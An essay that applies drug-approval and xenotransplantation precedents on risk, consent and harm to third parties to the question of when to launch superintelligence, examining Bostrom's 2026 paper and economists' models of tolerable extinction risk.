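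Cautious patients can refuse a drug that the FDA approves, but bold patients can't easily take one that it rejects. This is a reason to lean towards the bold patients' preference, though only a limited one, because patients need evidence to refuse wisely, and early approval can make that evidence harder to collect.

The most important assumption is that both kinds of loss fall on the same group. People with pancreatic cancer suffer if the FDA approves a useless drug and die if it rejects a good one. Before the trial, no patient knows which mistake the regulator will make, so each could accept a lenient standard as a gamble on her own behalf, even though some will end up worse off. The severity of the disease can justify leniency because the people who bear the extra risk also stand to gain.

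The best false-approval rate can fall sharply when a bad approval also harms people who don't have the disease. In the earlier example of a disease with a harm ratio of ten, if these outsiders together lose nine times as much as the patients do, the total harm of a bad approval is ten times what it was. The ratio then falls to one, and the best false-approval rate drops from 28% to 8%. The patients are as ill and as willing to take risks as before, and a regulator who counted only their losses would still choose 28%.

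Even the corrected figure leaves out consent, because the method adds up harms whether or not the people harmed agreed to the risk. This matters little for most drugs, since the patients at risk can refuse treatment, but the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm can't refuse the risk.

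## When does one patient's gamble put other people at risk?

A dying patient who takes an unproven drug can't pass its side effects on to anyone else. Her choice may still leave other patients worse off, because she may use up a scarce supply, spend other people's money or make it harder to learn whether the drug works. A few treatments could also make other people ill. The clearest example is an organ from an animal, which might carry an infection that spreads from the patient to people who never agreed to the operation.

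### What early access costs other patients

When a drug is scarce, treating one patient may leave less for the next patient or for a trial. The chief executive of Chimerix had a similar worry when he declined to supply the company's drug to Josh Hardy.

Early approval also uses public money. The inspector general's 2022 review of accelerated approval found that Medicare and Medicaid, which insure older and poorer Americans, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue. Some of those drugs may turn out to work, but taxpayers paid for all of them before anyone knew which ones did.

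Early access can also slow the trials that show whether a treatment works. This harm can be more serious, because it affects everyone who later gets the disease. Expanded access rules limit it by requiring that supplying a drug to patients not interfere with trials, and a few thousand requests a year, spread over many drugs, probably do little harm. No such limit applied when American doctors offered bone marrow transplants to women with breast cancer, and the trials of that treatment slowed.

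### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy kills cancer cells, but at high doses it also destroys the bone marrow, which makes blood. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors tried to get around this limit in women with breast cancer by taking out some of their marrow or blood-forming cells, giving them a dose of chemotherapy that might otherwise have killed them, and then putting the cells back. Similar transplants already worked against blood cancers, but in those diseases the marrow was cancerous and the transplant replaced it. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*, part of a guide to fair tests in medicine, quotes a newspaper as saying that the reasoning for breast cancer was completely different and untested. As many as five in 100 women died from the treatment.

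A woman whose cancer had spread could reasonably accept that risk if she thought the transplant might cure her. Her doctor didn't need the FDA's permission, because the chemotherapy drugs were already on sale and the agency doesn't license how doctors combine them.

A registry recorded 5,886 of these transplants for breast cancer between January 1989 and June 1995, according to *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous hematopoietic stem-cell support for breast cancer* (1997). The yearly number rose sixfold. Nobody has an exact count of the women treated outside trials, but they were the "overwhelming majority", according to a commentary in Relias Media's *Benefits of High-Dose Chemotherapy in Women with Metastatic Breast Cancer*. Later estimates put the American total for the whole period above 30,000.

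Two studies needed about 1,000 women between them, and enrolling them took seven years instead of the expected three or so. A woman who joined a randomized trial might be assigned to ordinary chemotherapy, but she could be sure of a transplant outside the trial if she could pay for it. Many insurers gave in to pressure and paid. Hospitals had little reason to discourage anyone, since they earned money and prestige from the procedure. *Testing Treatments* describes cut-price offers and one hospital corporation that made $128 million in 1998, largely from cancer centres that provided transplants.

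In an analysis of six randomized trials summarized by Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, 850 women whose cancer had spread took part. The disease took longer to get worse in the women who had transplants, but they did not live longer overall, and more of them died from the treatment. Of several trials reported in 1999, one from South Africa showed a clear benefit, but an audit the next year found that its lead researcher had misrepresented his work. By 2004, a review of all the evidence had found no convincing case for the transplants as a general treatment for breast cancer.

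Supporters could fairly say that the early trials were small. According to CancerNetwork, William Peters, a leading proponent, told a cancer meeting that researchers had needed 144 trials and 77,000 women to establish that ordinary chemotherapy after surgery helps. But few women joined the transplant trials, and doctors might have settled the question years earlier if even a quarter of the women who received transplants had done so in trials.

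The delay probably caused deaths. If 2,000 women a year had transplants during the four extra years, and three in 100 died of the treatment, it killed about 240 women. The real figures may have been higher or lower. One critic quoted in California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* thought lawmakers had made matters worse by requiring insurers to cover the transplants before anyone had shown that they worked.

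It would be unfair to blame the patients for the delay. Nobody has a duty to join a trial, and a woman who stays out of one fails to help the women who later lack its results, but she does not injure them. Doctors, hospitals and insurers had more power to prevent it, for example by offering the transplant only within trials while places were available. So the case justifies some limits on access, but these patients did not expose other people to a new danger, as patients who receive animal transplants could.

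### How an animal organ could start an epidemic

More than 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and about 12 of them die every day, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *A Second Chance at Life* (2026). Pigs could supply as many kidneys as surgeons need through xenotransplantation, the use of living animal organs, tissues or cells in people.

A transplanted animal organ makes it unusually easy for a virus to move between species. The organ bypasses the skin and gut, which normally keep infections out, and stays in the body for months or years. The patient also takes drugs that weaken her immune system so that it won't destroy the organ. Breeders can exclude many viruses by raising pigs in closed, regularly tested herds, but not porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), because their genes are part of the pig's own DNA.

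By 1997 researchers had shown that PERVs could infect human cells in the laboratory. Human blood serum can destroy these viruses, but the U.S. Public Health Service noted in its 2001 guideline on animal transplants that they become resistant after passing through human cells once. Genetic changes that protect a pig organ from human antibodies might also protect its viruses.

To start an epidemic, the virus would have to multiply in the patient's body and reach other people, perhaps through sex or blood, and each person infected would have to infect more than one other on average. HIV, which came from apes, did all of this. It also spread for years before anyone fell ill enough for doctors to notice, which is why the guideline treats a slow, silent infection as the main danger.

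Nobody has yet found a PERV infection in a patient. In the late 1990s researchers tested 160 people who had received treatments involving living pig tissue, some of them 12 years earlier, and found no transmission. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, a conference review from November 2026, reports no evidence of PERV transmission in animal experiments or early human transplants. Vets, scientists and surgeons who worked on the animal experiments have not reported infections, according to *Infectious Diseases and Clinical Xenotransplantation*. An epidemic is therefore unlikely, but *Kidney xenotransplantation*, a 2022 review, does not rule out a pandemic.

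### How small would the risk have to be?

Suppose that a transplant gives a patient ten extra years on average, and that an epidemic would kill a million people who would each have lived another 30 years. The expected loss to other people equals the patient's gain when the chance that her transplant starts an epidemic is

10 / (1,000,000 × 30), or one in three million.

Trials alone can't rule out such a small risk. If none of n people has caught an infection, statisticians can be 95% confident that the risk per person is below about 3/n. That limit is 1.9% for the 160 people tested in the 1990s, none of whom had lived with a whole pig organ. Even a trial in which none of 1,000 patients caught an infection would only lower the limit to 0.3%. So regulators also have to rely on what biologists know about the viruses, and on precautions that would stop an infection from spreading.

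An invented example shows how much those precautions could matter. Suppose one patient in 1,000 catches a pig virus, and one in 1,000 of those infections would start an epidemic if doctors did nothing. The risk is then one in a million per transplant, three times the break-even level. If doctors monitor the patients and catch nine out of ten dangerous infections in time, the risk falls to one in ten million, well below that level. The patient's own acceptable-risk threshold plays no part in this calculation, because a virus is just as likely to spread from a patient who would accept a 97% risk of dying on the operating table as from one who wouldn't.

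### Bach's case for public consent

Fritz Bach, a transplant surgeon who did research on animal organs, thought that doctors and patients should not decide alone whether to go ahead with animal transplants. In early 1998 he and his colleagues called for a moratorium on transplanting animal organs and tissues into people. The journalist Lisa Seachrist, reporting from a federal conference that January, wrote that Bach described animal transplants as the inverse of immunization. A vaccine protects the population, though a few of the people who get it may have a bad reaction, whereas an animal transplant may save the person who gets it but puts the population at risk. Bach concluded that the public needed a way to "offer its consent to the risk", and he wanted a national body to regulate the field if the moratorium ever ended.

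The comparison with vaccines is right about who bears the risk, but it understates how widely the benefits might spread. Anyone's kidneys can fail, so most people have some chance of needing a pig organ one day. That gives them a selfish reason to accept a small risk of infection. The reason is weaker for people who would refuse an animal organ and for people in poor countries who could never afford one, though an epidemic could still reach both groups.

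Daniel Salomon, a researcher on the conference panel, agreed with everything in Bach's paper except its conclusion. He thought scientists and officials were already discussing the risks in public and could continue without stopping trials. In October 1997, the FDA had in fact put every trial of pig tissue on hold until researchers had tests for PERVs and consent forms that explained the danger. It then let trials resume case by case, and one company was soon transplanting pig nerve cells into people with Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and Huntington's, the disease Rachel Reising will develop.

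Other governments came closer to what Bach wanted. Canada ran a nationwide public consultation and Australia held a national inquiry. Both then imposed a temporary moratorium, according to Cheng's comparison of the two countries. The US government held public workshops and received more than 140 written comments on its draft guideline, from virologists who wanted stricter rules and from transplant surgeons who called the draft an unnecessary intrusion. Despite this consultation, people who objected still had to share the risk. It is harder to say whether any public process could count as their consent, and the same question arises with AI.

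### What patients have to promise

The guideline asks a patient to accept duties that no ordinary drug trial imposes. Doctors should monitor her for life, even if the transplant fails and surgeons remove it. She should report any serious unexplained illness, tell the researchers whenever she moves, and never again donate blood, sperm, eggs or organs. The guideline also stresses the importance of a full autopsy when she dies. Researchers should keep her records and samples for 50 years, since some viruses take decades to cause disease.

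The patient should warn her close contacts about the risk and explain how to reduce it, with help from the research team if she wants it. Her sexual partners, and household members who share a razor or toothbrush with her, should not donate blood either, even though they did not choose the transplant and may not have wanted it.

A patient can't consent for these people. Doctors could ask her husband whether he accepts the risk, though what should happen if he refuses while she is dying is unclear. They could also ask the nurses who will handle her blood. But they can't ask everyone her husband or nurses might later infect, and *Bioethics and xenotransplantation from pig to human* points out that her contacts might not even know they were in danger. *Informed Consent in Clinical Research Involving Xenotransplantation*, from the federal advisory committee SACX, deals separately with intimate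 contacts, health workers and "community consent". The distinction makes sense because doctors can seek individual consent only from people they can identify in advance.

US rules for animal-to-human transplants are stricter when the animal's viruses are more likely to infect people. Monkeys and apes pose more of this risk because they are closely related to us. After 44 virologists and several medical societies objected to using their organs, the FDA announced in 1999 that it did not know enough to assess the risk. It told researchers not to propose such transplants until they had better evidence, and this policy applies even when a patient is willing to take the risk.

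### David Bennett's pig heart

At the end of 2021, David Bennett, a 57-year-old handyman from Maryland, was in hospital on a machine that did the work of his heart and lungs. He could not get a human heart, partly because he had a record of not following medical advice. The FDA allowed his surgeons to give him a pig's heart under expanded access, and they transplanted it on 7 January 2022. Bennett had called the operation a shot in the dark and said he wanted to live.

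*Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era* reports that the heart came from a pig with ten genetic changes and worked for seven weeks. Bennett died in March. By then his doctors had found porcine cytomegalovirus, a pig virus that had come with the heart. The virologist Denner concludes in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (2026) that the virus contributed to Bennett's death, and blames an unsuitable screening test, since better ones had been available from 2016. The virus multiplied inside the pig heart and probably harmed Bennett indirectly. It does not infect human cells, so it was no danger to his family or nurses.

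The case can still support worries about an epidemic. Bennett's team meant to give him a heart free of this virus but missed it, even though it was well known and researchers had good tests for it. Nobody can screen a pig for an undiscovered virus. But transplant teams did learn from the mistake, and *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (2026) calls strict screening for this virus essential.

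The case also shows a gap in the reasoning behind expanded access, because the doctor must compare only the treatment's danger to the patient with the disease's. Bennett was so close to death that almost any treatment would have passed this test, even a heart carrying a virus that could spread widely to other people. The FDA has to consider the public separately, and it has detailed guidance on how to do so for animal organs.

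Right to try has no such second check, because the 2018 Act makes no exception for treatments that could infect other people. A pig kidney might therefore qualify once it had completed a phase 1 trial. Congress should close this gap before the question arises.

### Pig kidneys reach clinical trials

American surgeons also gave the first pig kidneys to living patients under expanded access. Richard Slayman received one in Boston in March 2024 and died less than two months later, though his hospital found no sign that the transplant was the cause. Towana Looney lived with hers for 130 days before her body rejected it and surgeons removed it. Tim Andrews was the first person to use a pig kidney as a bridge to a human transplant. It kept him off dialysis for 271 days, and he later received a human kidney (Kuta, 2026, *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*).

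Formal trials have begun. United Therapeutics reported the first transplant in its EXPAND study in October 2025. The study starts with six patients and pauses for safety reviews before adding more, according to *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation*, an October 2026 review. A rival company, eGenesis, expects to start a 33-patient trial in 2027.

To join EXPAND, a patient must either be unable to have a human kidney transplant or be more likely to die or remain without one over the next five years than to receive one. A copy of the trial's registry entry on DecenTrialz lists a target of 50 participants aged 40 to 70 and a total duration of 2,604 weeks, or about 50 years, which is longer than almost any of them will live. A patient's poor prospects help her qualify for the trial, as they would for a risky drug, but she must still be monitored for the rest of her life.

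The two companies deal with PERVs differently. NYU Langone Health, where surgeons performed the first EXPAND transplant, describes ten genetic changes to the pigs that reduce rejection and control the kidney's growth. None of them disables PERVs. eGenesis does disable PERVs in its pigs, which removes one possible source of infection but not the danger from other viruses. If the companies' kidneys work equally well, regulators will have a good reason to prefer those from eGenesis, even if patients don't care about the difference.

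### Can a patient promise never to withdraw?

Lifelong monitoring conflicts with a basic rule of medical research, that participants may leave a study whenever they want. A patient could sincerely promise to have blood tests for life and change her mind five years later. Some ethicists propose that she waive the right to withdraw. They call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Others reply that if the transplants endanger the public enough to require such a waiver, surgeons aren't ready to perform them.

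Denner thinks the dilemma hardly exists in practice. A transplant patient needs drugs and regular care to stay alive, so she has a strong reason to keep seeing her doctors. If she stopped taking the drugs, her body would destroy the organ, and she would die and could no longer infect anyone.

This argument works well for hearts but less well for kidneys. Looney went back to dialysis after surgeons removed her pig kidney. A patient in her position no longer depends on the transplant team, and could refuse further tests for pig viruses and live for years. The guideline calls for monitoring after removal because an infection could outlast the organ. Bennett's history also shows that the patients with the least to lose are not always the most reliable about medical care.

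Children make the problem harder, because their parents would be making a lifelong promise for them. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* suggests that hospitals treat leaving the research and ending public health monitoring as separate decisions, and that they arrange funding for the monitoring before the operation. That seems better than a Ulysses contract, because forcing a healthy person to have blood tests for 50 years under a contract would be much harder to justify. A hospital can instead make it easy for former patients to keep coming in for tests, and public health authorities already have powers to act if someone develops a dangerous infection.

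### What regulators did when the risk could spread

American regulators gave dying patients a chance at animal organs, but on conditions that protect other people. They stopped the pig trials until researchers could test for the most worrying virus, and they did not allow primate organs at all. They allowed transplants of whole pig organs first in single patients and then in small trials. The system has weaknesses, since the 2001 guideline is not legally binding and nobody can be sure that patients will cooperate for life. Still, a patient's desperation has counted as a reason to let her risk her own life, but it has not settled how much risk she may impose on others.

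An AI catastrophe could be larger than an epidemic, and harder to reverse and contain. One that killed eight billion people would take 8,000 times as many lives as the epidemic in the earlier calculation, so the expected deaths would be equal only if it were 8,000 times less likely. Advanced AI might also save far more people than one transplant does, and a full comparison would have to count them. If a pig virus began to spread, doctors could stop the transplants, trace contacts and look for a treatment. They might act too late to prevent a disaster, as they did with HIV, but survivors could recover and learn from the mistake, which would be impossible after human extinction. Transplant risks are also easier to contain, because surgeons can treat six people, watch them for months and isolate anyone who falls ill. AI developers can start with small tests too, but a system that is dangerous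 only when it is powerful and widely used may pass them, and people can copy software around the world in minutes.

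## How has the comparison with dying patients been applied to AI?

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not terminally ill. In a February 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids this difficulty by treating the whole human race as the patient, since we will all die, most of us within a few decades, unless medicine changes completely. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to a heart bypass. The patient might have several months left, with a small risk of a fatal attack each day. Surgery could kill her, but if it works she gains many healthier years. Bostrom thinks other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette is misleading, because a person who refuses surgery for a fatal disease is still in danger, unlike a person who refuses to play roulette.

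The paper surprised people who knew Bostrom's earlier work, which had helped persuade many of them that preventing human extinction matters enormously for the sake of future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI, wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper came as "a bit of a shock".

### Why the threshold is 97%

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If it works, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises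 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The same formula gave the dying woman almost the same threshold, 97.5%, but mainly because she had only half a year to lose. The average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years to lose, and the threshold is high only because the gain is so large. If superintelligence added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would fall to 33%, about what a healthy man should accept for a similar gain. The surgery comparison therefore goes well beyond the precedent of drug rules, which make exceptions for people with little to lose but don't let healthy people take deadly risks for an enormous benefit that a company promises.

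### How long should the patient wait?

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, at the risk of dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk from AI by a constant percentage each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07%) and r the rate at which the risk from AI declines. His equations imply that people maximize their life expectancy by launching once the risk has fallen to

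(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Another year of waiting exposes each person to about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but it also removes part of the remaining risk from AI. That reduction gets smaller as the remaining risk falls, so eventually waiting adds more risk than it removes. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
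|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, a short wait is enough if safety research is very fast. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching at once is the best choice, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone. The longest waits are best when research moves at a moderate speed or the initial risk is extreme.

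Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess what superintelligence will be like. After it is built, he expects rapid progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best policy, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely. It can also be best to build the system sooner.

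Bostrom also considers what happens if developers don't know how dangerous their system is and have to test it. In his example, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch once the system has passed enough tests and keep working on it after failures, instead of setting a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test fails.

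### How much depends on the value of later years?

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year, and finds that it shifts the best launch date without overturning his general conclusions. Discounting has a much larger effect on the 97% threshold. At 3% a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years of life today, and an average of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The threshold therefore falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of killing everyone should prefer an immediate launch to none if she values all years equally, but not if she discounts them at 3%.

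Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launching AI. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Without discounting, the best wait is about nine years. A 3% discount rate raises it to 11, because the distant centuries that AI might add count for little. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to about seven years, because someone who discounts the future wants the better life to start soon.

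Extra years may also matter less to people who already expect many. Bostrom uses a mild version of this assumption, based on research in health economics. It lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93% for the choice between now and never, without discounting. Valuing a life by the square root of its length would lower it to 83%. Both are still far above any risk most people would consider sane, because the assumed gain is so large.

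### Who should want superintelligence sooner?

Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, while people who are young and comfortable can wait longer. His formula gives the size of this difference if each person's own death rate is used instead of the average. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

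| Average time left without AI | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | none |
| 10 years | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 years | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 years | 13% | 13 years |

The table assumes that cures are available on launch day. Bostrom points out that clinical trials would delay the medical benefits of AI slightly weaker than superintelligence, and trials or manufacturing could also delay the benefits of superintelligence itself. Suppose cures arrive five years after launch. A woman with a constant daily risk of death and an average of half a year left has only about one chance in 22,000 of living to see them. Her threshold for launching now instead of never falls from over 99.9% to 11%, while the average person's stays at 97%. If she had two years left, her threshold would still be 98%, because she would have an 8% chance of surviving to gain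 1,400 years of life. The people with the most to gain from speed are therefore those who are seriously ill but likely to survive for some years, rather than those closest to death.

Giving priority to the worse off would also bring the launch forward if the sick and the old count as worse off, since they have less to lose and may die before a safer launch. How much extra weight they should get is a question about collective decisions. But an 80-year-old, who has little time left, has also already had a long life and could be considered better off. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", about 70 years are enough for anyone, so the interests of the young should take priority and the launch should come later. He rejects this view because much of what makes extreme old age unappealing is illness and isolation, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients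 over 80 by Tsevat and colleagues, which shows that very old people value their remaining time but doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's.

### What the paper leaves out

All these calculations take a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist regardless of that choice. People who might be born in future centuries do not count, so human extinction is bad only because it kills those alive at the time. Bostrom left for later work an analysis that includes future generations. When readers challenged him, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He regards it as one element of a more complicated ethics and thinks philosophers should work out what each element implies.

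Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could go wrong. A government might impose a pause too early, drive development into secret military projects, or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. He looks most favorably on a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to do safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

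Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. He thinks they let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by treating it as just the result of a calculation, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Another critic expected people to cite the surgery comparison as vague support for speeding up AI development, although the calculation behind it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. That worry is reasonable, since the paper's conclusion repeats without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. But the calculations could still be correct even if their presentation is misleading.

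### Longer lives and economic models

Economists have reached a similar result from a different starting point. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, but when it is 2 or more, utility rises towards a ceiling. Jones then assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

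| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk for faster growth alone | For faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% when risk aversion is 2. Longer life accounts for most of the risk that Jones's cautious planner would tolerate because, as he puts it, deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". At his effective discount rate of 1%, a 100-year life expectancy is worth 50 years today and a 200-year one is worth about 67. That gain alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

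In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated how much risk would be tolerable in exchange for faster growth alone, without any medical benefit. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, the tolerable risk is about 45% when risk aversion is 1, but 0.28% when it is 1.5 and 0.001% when it is 2. The last two figures are so low partly because people in the model already live far above subsistence, so more wealth can add little to their utility. Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, which they think fit the evidence on individuals better. They also warn that a few political leaders or company heads with unusually little fear of catastrophe may make the decision for everyone.

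These models support part of the argument from dying patients. A fairly cautious society should accept very little risk of extinction if AI would only make people richer, but could accept a large risk if it would greatly lengthen their lives. How large depends heavily on how much longer people would live, which nobody knows. Doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of 25% to 30% in Jones's model, while a 35-fold increase justifies 97% in Bostrom's model without discounting.

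Counting future generations does not always lower the tolerable risk in these models. When Jones gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, because everyone born later would also live longer. However, this calculation compares launching AI now with never having it. If humanity could launch it later at a lower risk, future generations would get nearly all of the same benefit, and they would be more likely to exist. Jones says that his model omits this possibility and that delay may be the best choice. He does not regard any of his results as prescriptive, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

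### Whose preferences count?

Critics of Bostrom's paper object that a surgeon asks the patient what she wants, but his model has no such step. In the model, a planner adds up years of life and chooses the launch date that produces the most. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences of launching AI without settling who should decide.

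This justifies doing the calculation, but a doctor's advice should also reflect what the patient values. A model that assigned the same goal to all the lung cancer patients in the chemotherapy interviews would have been wrong about many of them. The world's eight billion people probably differ at least as much about superintelligence, and some don't want to live for centuries.

Häggström suspects that if the average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would reject even 1% and think the question crazy. He gives no survey evidence. If he is right, a defender of the model would have to say that most people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to gamble with their lives on that basis. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

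### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom argues that people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out in deciding when to launch AI. Many people would give up years of their own lives to protect their children. A grandmother may therefore want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they may want an earlier one for her sake.

That may be true of love between people alive today, but many people also want humanity to continue after they and everyone they know have died. Existing people hold this preference, so an analysis of what is good for them shouldn't ignore it merely because it concerns the future. In discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but said they belonged in the separate analysis he had set aside. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. His supporters point to falling birth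 rates and weak climate policies as evidence that most people care little about the distant future. But people who neglect the future in everyday choices can still be horrified by a plan that might end humanity.

Giving even a little weight to humanity's survival can make the best launch date much later. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best wait for existing people is then about nine years, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy under that plan for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. This sacrifice allows such a large reduction in risk because life expectancy changes slowly near its peak, so the first extra years of waiting lower it very little.

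The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. Each individual's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and a footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of people killed. One critic pointed out that the model would therefore justify killing 97% of humanity today if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since that raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this conclusion monstrous. Jones notes that his own model similarly treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people think extinction is worse.

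Growiec and Prettner suggest that people might reasonably be more cautious about humanity's survival than about their own, because a person who dies can leave children behind, while extinction kills the children too. A dying woman's willingness to accept a 97% risk to herself is therefore poor evidence that humanity should accept a similar risk of extinction, even though everyone is mortal.

### Fates worse than death

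In the surgery comparison, the worst outcome is a death that would have come anyway. Several critics thought AI could lead to much worse outcomes. A small group might use it to gain permanent control over everyone else, or a badly designed system might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One defender answered that nobody would need human slaves once machines could do all the work better. That would remove an economic motive for servitude, but cruelty and the enjoyment of power would remain as motives.

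Bostrom mentions that some people might survive the launch of a badly aligned superintelligence, but only as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of bad alignment. Survival is a benefit only if the survivors have lives worth living. If every catastrophe left people in a state as bad as success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 49%. It would fall just as far if only one catastrophe in ten left people in a terrible state, but that state was ten times as bad. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption. Still, even a small chance of such an outcome is worth considering, just as a patient would be right to consider a small chance that surgery would leave them alive in agony.

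### Could the cure come from somewhere else?

A risky operation is much less attractive if a safer treatment may soon be available. Critics of the race to build superintelligence often point to AlphaFold, a specialized AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such tools might help scientists cure diseases without being able to take over the world. Other critics put their hopes in ordinary research on ageing, or in making future scientists more intelligent. They complain that Bostrom modelled many rates of progress in AI safety but never estimated the chance that one of these alternatives would succeed.

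That chance would change the result a lot. Suppose the average person has a 50% chance of getting a 1,400-year life without superintelligence. Her life expectancy if nobody launches it then rises from 40 years to 720, and her threshold falls from 97% to 49%. Even a 10% chance lowers it to 87%. Bostrom does consider how a medical breakthrough would affect timing. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

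He agreed with his critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is one more reason for any pause to come late. One researcher on ageing was more pessimistic, arguing that without AI as generally capable as a human, the chance that anyone alive today will reach 200 is practically zero.

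These alternatives mostly help people who have time to wait. A healthy 30-year-old can reasonably hope to benefit from research that slows ageing within a few decades, but a 75-year-old with heart failure can't. Safer alternatives therefore weaken the case for taking risks on behalf of humanity as a whole much more than they weaken the case a dying person might make for herself.

Cryonics is the main exception. A company preserves a person at very low temperature after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure her. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain for revival, but notes that almost nobody uses them. People may dislike the idea of waking up without their friends, and most people probably doubt that cryonics would work. Cryonics is much closer to the drug precedent than superintelligence is, because the patient gambles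 on an unproven technology after she has run out of other options, and only she bears the loss if it fails.

### Do people with little time left want more speed?

One man who had worried about AI for 25 years lost his mother to bacterial meningitis within a few weeks of her first symptoms. Her family history suggested that she could have lived another five to twenty years. He believed that medicine would soon start to extend lives faster than people age, so he thought she might have narrowly missed the chance to live much longer. Before her death, he had found it easy to say that AI developers should slow down. Afterwards, he knew what people could lose through delay, but he still feared that AI would kill everyone and didn't conclude that developers should speed up.

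People who replied to him were just as divided. A man whose father had Parkinson's disease said he would not risk everyone's life even to save his father, his partner or himself. Another, who was 50 and in imperfect health, expected to die around the time AI might make much longer lives possible. He still argued for slowing development as much as possible, even though a small change in its speed could decide whether he lived. On the other side, one reader was nearly certain that everyone alive today would be dead by 2150 if AI research stopped. Häggström, who is 58, also has fewer years left than most people, but he fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

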